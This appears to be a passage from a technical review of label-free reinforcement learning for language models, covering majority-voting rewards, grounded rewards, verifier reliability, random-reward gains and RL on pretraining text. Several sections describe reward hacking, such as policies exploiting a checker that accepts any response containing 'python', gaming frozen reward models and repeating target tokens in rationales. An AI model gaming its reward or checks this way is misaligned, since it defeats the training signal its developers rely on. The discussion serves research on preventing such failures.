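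Even two gold updates differ if they come from different prompts. When the researchers split the prompts into halves A and B, the gold updates from the two halves had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, depending on the model. They therefore corrected the comparison for this sampling noise:

$$c_\infty=\frac{\cos(G^A_{\mathrm{mv}},G^B_{\mathrm{gold}})}{\sqrt{\cos(G^A_{\mathrm{gold}},G^B_{\mathrm{gold}})\,\cos(G^A_{\mathrm{mv}},G^B_{\mathrm{mv}})}}$$

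For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this value is 0.399 divided by the square root of 0.438 × 0.362, or about 1. Across five Qwen and Llama models, the reported values ranged from 0.997 to 1.013, with any excess over 1 due to sampling error. The estimates for the two Llama models are less precise, with confidence intervals that extend down to 0.92 and 0.94.

A corrected cosine of 1 applies to an unlimited batch. On actual batches during the training of Qwen3-4B-Base, the cosine was 0.927 at the start, 0.810 at step 10 and 0.972 at step 20. Wilson and colleagues have no explanation for the dip at step 10.

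They then corrupted gold labels on purpose in experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One method flipped rewards at random. The other flipped the rewards of the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, so that every prompt pushed the model toward short, wrong answers.

| Reward | Rewards that differ from gold | Corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
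| Flips by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Flips by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

Flipping rewards at random left the update's direction intact, but flipping the same share by length removed nearly all of its alignment with the gold direction. With 31% of rewards flipped by length, the update pointed slightly away from the gold direction.

The length rule is an extreme case. An off-the-shelf reward model, which also has preferences that recur across prompts, scored 0.982. Its errors were more coherent than those of the length rule, so coherence alone does not determine the damage. The damage also depends on how large the errors are and how directly they oppose the gold update.

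Two features of the comparison favor voting. First, it includes only prompts on which the gold rewards differ within the group, because the gold update is zero on the rest. Voting still trains on many of the excluded prompts, including some on which every rollout is wrong. When Wilson and colleagues restored the excluded prompts for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine remained close to 1, but misdirection in the actual batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. Second, a third of the model's first responses contained no answer that the program could extract. Both rewards are 0 for such responses, so some of the agreement may come from teaching the model to state an answer at all.

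### From one update to a long run

Two updates that point the same way can still lead to different models after many steps. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with votes and once with gold labels, using the same 256 prompts at each step. After 20 steps, single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 points with gold labels. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 attempts (maj@64) rose from 0.747 to 0.772 with votes and to 0.845 with gold labels. Voting thus achieved about nine tenths of the gold-label gain in single-answer accuracy but only about a quarter of the gain in maj@64. This would be expected if voting mostly made the model repeat answers it already favored.

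The run also corrected some wrong majorities. Among the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, 66 began with a wrong majority, and 13 of these became right, nearly three times as many as resampling alone would change. The run did not train on these problems, apart from one exact copy and two close matches, so the correction must have come through the shared weights. Of the 68 majorities that began right, three became wrong.

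A larger batch does not seem to close the gap to gold labels. With the batch doubled to 512 prompts, voting was still behind at step 10, although the difference was within the margin of error. The researchers also checked whether errors cancel across steps. Between steps 3 and 11, errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.400 for gold gradients, so the accumulated error grew slightly faster than a random walk but more slowly than the gold signal. If the average cosine stayed at 0.030, the shared part of the error would outweigh the random part after about 33 steps.

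Twenty steps of 256 prompts is 5,120 prompts, a short time compared with the runs that collapsed. In a run by He and colleagues that also used 16 rollouts per prompt, voting collapsed within 220 steps of 64 prompts, or about 14,000 prompts. Their model was the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and in their comparison the 4B model became unstable sooner.

The protection that scattered answers provide also weakens during training. As sharpening concentrates wrong rollouts on one answer, more of them match the wrong pseudo-label and earn a reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a voting run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps. The two groups' results therefore mostly concern different stages of training, since votes can give nearly the right update early on and still lead to collapse.

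### Why small datasets stay stable

The two accounts do conflict on repeated prompts. Wilson et al. expect voting to fail when training returns to the same prompts until their errors accumulate, and they recommend fresh, varied prompts. He et al. found the opposite when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Every run lasted 600 steps of 32 problems, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more showed reward hacking. Across three random seeds, the 512-problem run always collapsed and the 32-problem run never did.

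He and colleagues suggest that a small set causes local overfitting, in which the model memorizes a few answers without changing its general behavior. As evidence, they report a KL divergence from the starting model of only 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems, about half the figure for 512 problems. Learning may also have stopped early, because the rollouts on 32 problems soon agreed and a unanimous group contributes nothing to an update. If that is why the small set is safe, the result is little evidence about whether errors cancel.

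The stability of training on a small set of problems suits test-time training, where the set is small anyway. He et al. trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, and accuracy rose and then held steady on both those problems and AIME 2024. When they trained on the larger DAPO-17k dataset with the same batch size, accuracy rose and then fell.

They also built a set of 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and held more than 40% of the votes. One or two of the sampled majorities happened to be right in the first few steps, but none were after 100 steps. The model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. This fits the claim by Wilson and colleagues that a wrong answer to one problem need not make a model worse at others. It does not show that the votes taught the model anything useful, because some models improve under almost any reward.

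### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from gold labels. Rewarding incorrect answers added 24.1 points, and rewarding only the answer's format added 13.8. Majority voting added 27.1 points, only 5.7 more than random rewards. A gain from voting on this model is therefore weak evidence that the votes supplied useful information.

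The effect is puzzling because random rewards favor right and wrong answers equally. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to GRPO's clipping rule, which can strengthen behaviors that are already common. With a 20% limit, for instance, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops being pushed up once it passes 0.012, while a token at 0.9 would have a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. In Qwen2.5-Math, the common behavior was reasoning in computer code.

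Another explanation is *contamination*, the presence of test problems in a model's earlier training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards barely improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500 or made it worse. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

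Part of the apparent improvement may also come from a low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that the official chat template, the standard formatting around a prompt, sharply reduced the accuracy of the untrained Qwen models. Training can then recover points that a different prompt would have gained without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a prompt that includes a few worked examples.

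Later work has weakened each of these explanations but has not settled the matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data was uncontaminated because none of the datasets are listed as sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That does not rule out contamination of the test data. Gupta and Joshi cite findings that the clipping effect is too small to account for the gains, and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

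In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence against contamination as a complete explanation. They trained successive versions of OLMo-2, an open model, on newly generated arithmetic problems with random rewards. One version rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, although its average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. An earlier version gained 0.6 points on average when trained on the same rollouts and rewards, so the difference must come from what each version had already learned.

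Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens while keeping the instruction to solve a math problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. At least in some runs, training can evidently bring out an existing ability without any information about which answers are right.

This uncertainty affects most research on label-free training. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Wilson and colleagues trained with votes and gold labels but not with random rewards, so the majorities that training corrected might have been corrected even if the votes were uninformative. Their gradient comparison is less exposed to this problem because it includes two Llama models and a random reward, which gave an update with a cosine similarity near zero to the update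 from gold labels.

### Errors that many problems share

Training experiments support the distinction between scattered and shared errors more directly. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. It reached 75.9% without the errors. In another experiment, on arithmetic tasks, the checker wrongly accepted any response that contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker, because the model could earn the reward in the same way on every problem. Random errors can also make training fail. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were reversed.

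A majority vote can have the same weakness if a model repeats one mistake throughout a subject. Suppose it always expands a − (b − c) as a − b − c. Its rollouts will agree on wrong answers to many algebra problems, and each of those votes will reward the same faulty step. Adding more such problems to the batch strengthens the error. Widely held misconceptions could have this effect in other fields.

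Without labels, it is hard to tell whether errors are scattered or recurring, because calculating error coherence requires the gold update. A small labeled sample could reveal a recurring error, but high agreement among rollouts could not. Scattered errors do limited harm early in training because the rest of the batch outweighs them. Grounding matters most where the same error recurs across problems, since neither more votes nor a larger batch will remove it.

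## What makes a reward grounded

Voting cannot remove an error that the policy repeats, because the policy supplies both the attempts and the standard for judging them. A grounded reward takes that standard from elsewhere and keeps it fixed. Let v_θ(x, y) be the reward that rollout y to prompt x receives while the policy's weights are θ. The reward is *grounded* if

$$v_{\theta}(x,y)=v_{\theta'}(x,y)$$

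for every prompt, every rollout and any two sets of weights that the policy passes through during training. If the checker involves chance, the condition applies to its probability of accepting the rollout.

Three of the eight rollouts in the earlier group end in 15. An answer key gives each of them a reward of 1 before and after any update. With voting, the same text gets 0 while 12 is the leading answer and 1 once 15 takes the lead.

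The condition applies to the reward, before GRPO turns it into an advantage. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so even with an answer key, a correct rollout's advantage depends on the rest of the group. It is +0.625 when three of eight rollouts are correct and +0.125 when seven are. This advantage shrinks as the policy improves, but it never becomes negative.

### Soundness, coverage and resistance to optimization

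A grounded reward can still be wrong. An answer key that lists 12 by mistake will reward 12 for the whole run, and a flawed test suite can likewise reward an incorrect program. The arithmetic checker that accepted any response containing the word "python" was also grounded, as is a reward decided by a coin flip, since its odds do not depend on the policy.

A verifier is *sound* if every output it accepts is right. Researchers usually measure something weaker, the share of the current policy's accepted outputs that are right. An ungrounded reward can score well on this measure. For example, if a policy's most common answer is right on every training problem, voting accepts the same outputs as an answer key. But later updates can change which answer is most common, as happened after the extinction window.

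*Coverage* is the range of tasks that a verifier can check. Majority voting covers any question with a short final answer, while a proof checker covers only statements in a formal language. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a drug target is promising, which nobody yet knows how to translate into such a language.

*Resistance to optimization* means that the verdicts stay accurate while training searches for outputs with high rewards. A perfectly sound verifier has this property, but one that makes rare errors may not, even if it is grounded. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and also one trick that gives a wrong answer. On a problem where 30% of rollouts are right and 1% use the trick, 97% of the accepted rollouts are right. On a harder problem where only 0.1% are right and 1% use the trick, only 9% of the accepted rollouts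 are right. Training that raises the probability of all accepted rollouts equally would leave the policy using the trick about nine times in ten on the harder problem.

Reddy M and Karmakar tested this with short programs, whose true score came from running them. They trained a simple model to predict the score from a program's instructions, froze it, and used it to pick the best of N candidates. The true score of its picks started at 0.079, peaked near N = 512, and had dropped to 0.104 by N = 2,048. Picking by the true score instead reached 0.831. In a separate GRPO experiment, a frozen reward model's scores kept rising while the reward from execution fell by 90%.

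Their theory shows that an imperfect verifier is costly even when the policy cannot exploit it. If true quality G and the verifier's score P follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, both in standard units, the expected quality of the candidate with the highest score is

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{i^*}]=\rho\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\le N}P_i\Big]$$

With ρ = 0.5, selection achieves half the gain of a perfect verifier. It would need nearly 3,000 candidates to match what a perfect verifier gains from 16. The formula predicts slower progress but never a decline, so the drop in the experiment must come from errors the formula leaves out, such as high scores earned by a trick.

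In the GRPO experiment, retraining the reward model on a 10% sample of execution results kept the executed reward about six times as high as with the frozen model. The retrained model is not strictly grounded, because the policy's outputs determine which examples it learns from, but it did better because its new labels came from running programs. The experiments were small, but they show that a reward that changes in response to sound evidence can be safer than a fixed one with exploitable errors.

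### Where the task, the answer and the check come from

Yang and colleagues distinguish the source of a reward from the source of the tasks. For label-free methods, it also helps to divide the reward into the reference answer and the check that compares a rollout with it.

| Method | Task | Reference answer | Check | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR with gold labels | People | People | Program compares answers | Yes |
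| Majority voting | People | The policy | Program compares answers | No |
| R-Zero | A second model in training | The policy | Program compares answers | No |
| Next-word prediction | A document | The document | Program compares words | Yes |
| Integration | Any source | None needed | Program compares numbers | Yes |

Every method in the table uses a fixed program for the check. Majority voting and R-Zero are ungrounded because the policy supplies the reference answer, so calling their rewards "rule-based" leaves out the most important fact about them.

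The source of the task matters less for grounding. A policy could write its own integrals, and the numerical check would still return a fixed result for each proposed solution. But the policy could also write only easy integrals and learn little, even though the reward is perfectly reliable. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that the supply of useful tasks has to grow with the supply of rewards.

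### Votes weighted by code

Some methods combine a fixed check with evidence from the policy. T³RL, the method of Liao and colleagues, adds program execution to majority voting. For each rollout, a second model writes a short Python program that computes the answer from the problem statement, with the rollout as a hint. If the program's output t_i matches the rollout's answer a_i, the rollout counts as ω votes instead of one:

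$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\mathbb{1}[a_i=a],\qquad w_i=\begin{cases}\omega & \text{if } t_i=a_i\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose ω is 5, and the programs confirm two of the three rollouts ending in 15 and none of the five ending in 12. The answer 15 then wins by 11 votes to 5. If the policy later gives 12 seven times and 15 once, 12 wins by 7 votes to 5 even if a program confirms the single 15. A confirmed rollout ending in 15 now gets a reward of 0 instead of 1, although its program gives the same result. T³RL is therefore not grounded, but a wrong answer needs a larger majority to win than under plain voting.

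T³RL beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from TTRL's 15.8% to 20.8%. A verifier model that judged the rollouts without running any code achieved half of that gain, reaching 18.3%. On MATH-500 the gains were only one to two points. The largest gain came on the logic puzzles where plain voting had made the model worse. There the verifier translated each solution into logical constraints for a solver to check, and accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5%.

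The weak step is the translation into code. In the main experiment, the verifier judged 73.2% of rollouts correctly, but fewer than 40% of those it approved were right. At most about a fifth of all rollouts were therefore right, so rejecting every rollout would have been more accurate. The approvals were still useful because approved rollouts were right more often than the rest. This also explains why giving approved rollouts extra votes worked better than discarding the others.

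T³RL with a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier averaged 14.3%, below TTRL's 15.7%. The verifier often wrote code that simply printed the rollout's answer, so running the code confirmed that answer whether or not it was correct.

### A different model, or a frozen copy, as judge

*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) scores a response by how probable its tokens are under a different, frozen model. This reward is grounded because the frozen model gives a fixed response the same score throughout training. However, the reward measures how predictable the response is, which is only loosely related to whether it is right.

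If π_φ is the frozen model, the average log-probability it assigns to the policy's responses is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x)\right]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\phi\right]-H(\pi_\theta)$$

where H is the policy's entropy. Maximizing this quantity makes the policy imitate the frozen model and also makes its responses less varied. Without any other constraint, the best policy always gives the frozen model's single most probable response, even if that response is wrong. The method's main version scores tokens one at a time, so the formula describes it only approximately. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that the policy could drift toward the verifier's style. They did not see this happen, but they did not test long runs.

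The paper also applies the method to open-ended requests, which majority voting cannot handle. In comparisons judged by two large language models, trained models beat their untrained versions 52.5% to 71.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The method won only 44.0% of comparisons against a model trained on preference data, although the paper claims that it matches that model.

The choice of verifier explains only part of the improvement. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the best verifier from another model family gave a win rate of 70.0%. Using Qwen2.5-0.5B as its own verifier gave 63.0%, and a verifier with random weights still gave 55.8%.

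A frozen copy of the policy is the hardest case for the definition. Its verdicts count as grounded because they cannot change, but they start with all the policy's errors. Suppose a trainer records the policy's majority answers once, before training, and 30% are wrong. The same 30% stay wrong for the whole run, and training pushes the policy toward them. With live voting, the share of wrong labels could grow, as it did in R-Zero, or shrink if the policy corrects some of its majority answers.

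The fixed-vote experiment described earlier, in which accuracy fell to zero, used frozen labels. Grounding prevents a reward from picking up new errors from the policy, but it doesn't correct errors the reward had at the start. A useful judge must therefore also make different errors from the policy.

### Buying a few gold labels

A trainer can also use gold labels for some problems and majority votes for the rest. Only the problems with gold labels then have grounded rewards. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, with gold labels for 20% of the training problems. The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on six math benchmarks.

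| Training labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Votes only (TTRL) | 32.0% |
| Gold for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 32.2% |
| Gold for 20% chosen with the answers known, votes for the rest | 35.0% |
| Gold for 20% chosen by CARE, some votes, remainder dropped | 37.1% |
| Gold for all | 41.1% |

Labeling a random fifth of the problems barely helped, and training still collapsed. Training on those gold labels alone worked better than adding votes for the other 80%. The grounded part of the data was too small to counteract the errors in the rest.

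To choose problems, Wang, Lu and colleagues measure the distance between the advantages that a gold label would give and those that the vote gives:

$$s=\lVert A_{\mathrm{gold}}-A_{\mathrm{vote}}\rVert_2$$

If the vote is right, s is zero and the gold label adds nothing. In the group with five answers of 12 and three of 15, where the vote reverses every advantage, s is 5.66, the maximum for eight rollouts. If the three minority rollouts instead give another wrong answer, s is only 2.83. The gold label then removes a harmful update but cannot move the policy toward the right answer, because no rollout produced it.

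Calculating s requires the gold label, so the practical method, CARE, estimates s with two small networks trained on the labels bought so far. One predicts whether a vote is right, and the other predicts how large s would be if the vote is wrong. CARE keeps the votes that seem reliable, at reduced weight, buys labels where the predicted s is large, and drops the other problems. It beat even the method that used the true answers to select which labels to buy, because that method kept all the remaining votes. Much of CARE's advantage must therefore come from dropping doubtful votes rather than from choosing which labels to buy.

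### The argument that external rewards scale

The first premise in He and colleagues' case for external rewards is that what a model already knows limits any intrinsic reward. This is true of information, since a majority vote adds no facts from outside the policy and its prompts. It is less clear that ability is limited in the same way. The answer to a math problem follows from the question, so a model could in principle work out much more than it can currently answer. TTRL has also produced models whose single answers are more accurate than the original model's majority vote. The collapse experiments are better evidence for a practical limit on long runs than for a fixed ceiling.

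The second premise, that external signals are independent of the policy's internal state, is essentially the definition of grounding. It holds for a compiler or a proof checker, but not for everything He and colleagues call external. Their experiment on external rewards uses the policy to judge its own answers, so the verdicts can change whenever the policy is updated.

They also claim that checkers do not weaken as models improve, but this is true only of sound checkers. A compiler's result for a given program stays the same, but a better or more heavily trained policy writes different programs. The share of accepted outputs that are right can therefore fall without any change to the checker, as in the example of the trick. The reliability of a test suite or a learned judge depends on whether the policy finds its errors.

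The last premise is that data and computation are plentiful. Unlabeled text is far more abundant than labeled problems, and many checks take little computation. But the policy still has to generate the rollouts, and the amount of text is a poor guide to its quality. Checks that take little computation exist for only some subjects, and more computing power does not produce one for the drug-target claim.

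If these premises hold for a task, the reward can remain informative for longer than a vote can. To conclude that training will keep improving the model, we must also assume that reinforcement learning can turn a reliable reward into new abilities, which is disputed even when the reward comes from gold labels.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained by RLVR with the same models before that training. Their measure, *pass@k*, gives a model k attempts at a problem and counts it as solved if at least one attempt is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

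$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A model can improve at one attempt while getting worse at many. The following hypothetical example has two problems:

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 56% |

Training makes the model much more reliable on A but almost eliminates its correct answers to B, a loss that pass@1 alone would not reveal.

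Yue and colleagues found this pattern in math, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On the science and math benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

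Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, because a model given hundreds of attempts can guess a right answer without valid reasoning. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems on GSM8K and five of six on AIME 2024. Programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

Their evidence that the reasoning came from the base model is more limited. They measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model, and found them among the solutions the base model was likely to write. That test covered only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model. Also, any language model will eventually produce any text given enough attempts, so a claim about what a base model "can" do depends on the number of attempts. They used up to 1,024, which is at least practical.

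They also tested *distillation*, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model scored higher than its base model at every k, probably because the stronger model's solutions, unlike a reward of 0 or 1, contained reasoning that the base model rarely or never produced.

If Yue and colleagues are right, gold-label training is also largely sharpening. But unlike voting, it can directly correct a wrong majority as long as some attempts are right. There is plenty of room for this kind of improvement, since across six training algorithms, a trained model's accuracy on one attempt remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

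Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) gave the main reply in *ProRL*. They argue that earlier training runs were too short, and that prolonged training uncovers strategies that base models cannot reach even with extensive sampling. This does not directly contradict Yue and colleagues, who limited their conclusion to the methods of the time and called for training at a larger scale.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that extending one training run caused a sharp drop in programming scores. The remedy was to restart the optimizer and make the current policy the new reference model for the KL penalty. Such resets let the policy move further from its base model while a reward based on gold labels continues to favor right answers, but under majority voting they let the policy reinforce a wrong answer further.

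According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, improvement from prolonged training slowed after thousands of steps, then stopped or reversed. The paper proposes BroRL, which uses more rollouts instead of more steps. Yue and colleagues had tried a smaller increase, from 8 to 32 rollouts per problem. This raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

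In 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether reinforcement learning can take models beyond their initial knowledge. He et al. expect that external rewards can, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) directly answers the question in the title of Yue et al.'s paper. The evidence for a limit is strongest for ordinary RLVR runs on models of up to 32 billion parameters, while the evidence against it comes from much longer training. Neither side has shown what happens when models train that long on a grounded reward without gold labels.

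## Rewards from predicting or reconstructing raw text

Ordinary documents are the most plentiful source of grounded rewards that need no gold labels. A trainer hides part of a text, the policy predicts it, and the reward comes from comparing the prediction with the original words.

Pretraining already learns from this target. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, show that ordinary next-token training is equivalent to reinforcement learning with rollouts one token long. If x_t is the author's token and x_{<t} is the text before it, then

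$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[a=x_t]}{\pi_\theta(a\mid x_{<t})}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x_{<t})\right]$$

The policy samples a token a, and the reward is 1/π_θ(a | x_{<t}) if a matches the actual next token in the text and 0 otherwise. If the actual token has a probability of 0.05, the reward for sampling it is 20, but the policy samples it only once in 20 tries on average, so the expected reward is 1, as it is at every position. With a flat reward of 1 for a match, the update for this token would be a twentieth as strong.

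Newer methods have the model reason before it predicts the text. A document contains the result of its author's thinking but often little of the thinking, so ordinary training gives the model little reasoning to imitate. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for the final prediction, so it can train reasoning without written examples of it.

The forerunner of these methods, Quiet-STaR (Zelikman et al., 2024), trains a model to write rationales that help it predict the next tokens. According to *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong et al., 2025), models tend to exploit Quiet-STaR's reward by repeating the target token in the rationale, which can then be just a guess rather than an argument.

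Although He and colleagues list thinking-augmented pre-training (TPT) alongside the methods below, it appears to be supervised training rather than reinforcement learning. Another model apparently writes an explanation for each document, and the trainee learns the document and explanation together with the ordinary next-token loss, without a reward.

### Predicting the next token

Dong and colleagues' reinforcement pre-training (RPT) hides everything after a chosen point in a document. Their example cuts the sentence "Electric force grows with charge size and decreases with distance squared" after "charge". The policy reasons about what comes next and marks its prediction, and GRPO compares eight such responses.

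Let ȳ be the bytes of the prediction, l their number, and x̄ the bytes of the hidden text. The reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\bar y=\bar x[1{:}l]\text{ and a token of the hidden text ends at byte }l\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The predictions "size" and "size and" both earn 1. The prediction "siz" earns 0 because it stops inside a token, and "magnitude" earns 0 although it means much the same as "size". A longer prediction can be right only if its first token is right, so the policy never gets a lower reward by predicting only that token.

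This reward is grounded because a fixed program makes the comparison. Dong and colleagues call it intrinsic because it comes from the corpus, but it is external in the terms used here. They also tried a variant that gives a wrong token partial credit equal to the probability the policy assigned to it. This variant performed about as well in their tests, but it is not grounded, because the policy gets more reward for wrong tokens it is more confident in.

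Many tokens are easy to predict without reasoning. To find the harder ones, Dong and colleagues run a 1.5-billion-parameter model over the documents and measure its entropy over the 16 most likely next tokens. They train only on tokens where this entropy is high.

The policy was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had already learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The text came from OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems with solutions, and the main run lasted 1,000 steps with 256 contexts each. The table shows next-token accuracy on held-out OmniMATH text, grouped by entropy.

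| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RPT, direct prediction | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Before RPT, with reasoning | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| After RPT, with reasoning | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

At first, the model predicted far less accurately with reasoning than without it, partly because it misunderstood the task. A different prompt raised its initial accuracy with reasoning from 3% to 6%. Most of the gain from training therefore restored accuracy that the model already had when it predicted directly. After training, reasoning beat direct prediction by 3 to 4 points, but the model wrote up to 8,192 tokens to predict a single token.

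The training also raised the model's accuracy on ordinary questions, from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro and from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. In Dong and colleagues' own scores, the trained model leads a 32-billion-parameter model by 14.6 points on MMLU-Pro, though they claim a lead of about 22. The larger model had to answer without reasoning.

On 200 questions with verifiable answers, RPT raised the model's score from 51.2% to 56.3%. Further training with RLVR raised it to 58.3%, compared with 52.7% for the original model after the same RLVR training. Ordinary next-token training on the same text was a weak control. It reduced the score to 10.7%, presumably because the written solutions taught the model to stop reasoning at length. Dong and colleagues did not compare RPT with another method using the same amount of computation.

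OmniMATH's worked solutions are also very different from raw text. When the hidden token belongs to the final answer of a solution, predicting it is the same task as matching a gold label. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn from worked solutions with RPT, but it gives little evidence about whether they can learn from web pages in general.

Next-token accuracy was still rising at 1,200 steps, but the run was too short to rule out a later decline like the one under majority voting.

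### Predicting the next sentence

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, hide a whole sentence instead of a token. Their method, RLPT, alternates between two tasks. The policy sees only the text before the hidden sentence in the first task, but in the second it also sees the sentence that follows, which narrows the possibilities.

Two sentences can mean the same thing but share few words, so requiring an exact match would reject many good predictions. A second language model therefore judges whether the prediction has the same meaning as the author's text, and returns 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

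Li and colleagues first required the prediction to match exactly one sentence. Suppose the author wrote "The sine term vanishes. The integral is therefore 2a." and the policy predicted both statements in one sentence. The strict rule gave this prediction a reward of 0 because it went beyond the first sentence. Li and colleagues call the strict rule's mistakes false positives, but a rejected good prediction is a false negative. Under the revised rule, the judge sees several of the author's sentences and accepts any prediction that matches the beginning of that passage. This change led to longer responses and better math scores.

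It also encourages short, safe predictions, because they make fewer claims that could be wrong. The judge is another possible weakness. If it stays frozen, its verdicts are grounded, but the policy can still learn wording that the judge accepts by mistake. Li and colleagues do not name the judge model.

They gathered text from Wikipedia, arXiv and online conversations, removed duplicates and test questions, and filtered it for quality. Before RLPT, each model learned to follow instructions from supervised examples. The results for Qwen3-4B-Base on math, with one attempt per problem, were:

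| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction training only | 83.6% | 20.6% | 21.9% |
| Then RLPT | 87.4% | 27.2% | 27.2% |
| Then RLVR | 89.1% | 27.6% | 27.7% |
| Then RLPT and RLVR | 90.6% | 29.9% | 29.0% |

On the two AIME tests, RLPT came within half a point of training with gold labels. But for the math experiments, Li and colleagues added selected questions and answers to the corpus. Some of the hidden sentences may have contained those answers, so the comparison does not show what unlabeled text can do on its own.

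Results outside math depend less on that addition. Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 77.8% to 80.8% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and from 31.3% to 39.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Llama-3.2-3B gained nothing on MMLU but 11.6 points on GPQA-Diamond. It started there at 16.7%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so part of its gain probably came from learning to state a valid choice.

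None of these comparisons includes a baseline trained by ordinary next-token prediction on the same text with the same amount of computation, so the gains could come from the reward, from more exposure to good text, or from more practice at writing long responses.

### Rewarding a thought for improving a prediction

A reward of 0 or 1 gives no credit to reasoning that makes the right token more likely but still not the policy's choice. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, measure that improvement. The policy writes a thought c, then assigns a probability to the author's next token. A second copy of the model, p̄, predicts the same token without a thought. The reward is

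$$r(c)=\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)-\log \bar p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

If the thought raises the true token's probability from 0.05 to 0.20, the reward is ln(0.20/0.05) = ln 4, or about 1.39. If it makes the policy confident in another token and lowers the true token's probability to 0.01, the reward is about −1.61. The average reward over the tokens that authors write equals the reduction in prediction error, measured as cross-entropy.

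The copy is a moving average of the policy. After each step it keeps 99.9% of its old weights and takes 0.1% from the current policy. RLP then compares several thoughts for the same context by subtracting their mean reward and multiplying by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of thoughts. With four thoughts and a baseline probability of 0.05, the numbers could be:

| Probability of the true token after the thought | Reward | Advantage |
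|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | +1.39 | +2.23 |
| 0.05 | 0 | +0.38 |
| 0.02 | −0.92 | −0.84 |
| 0.01 | −1.61 | −1.77 |

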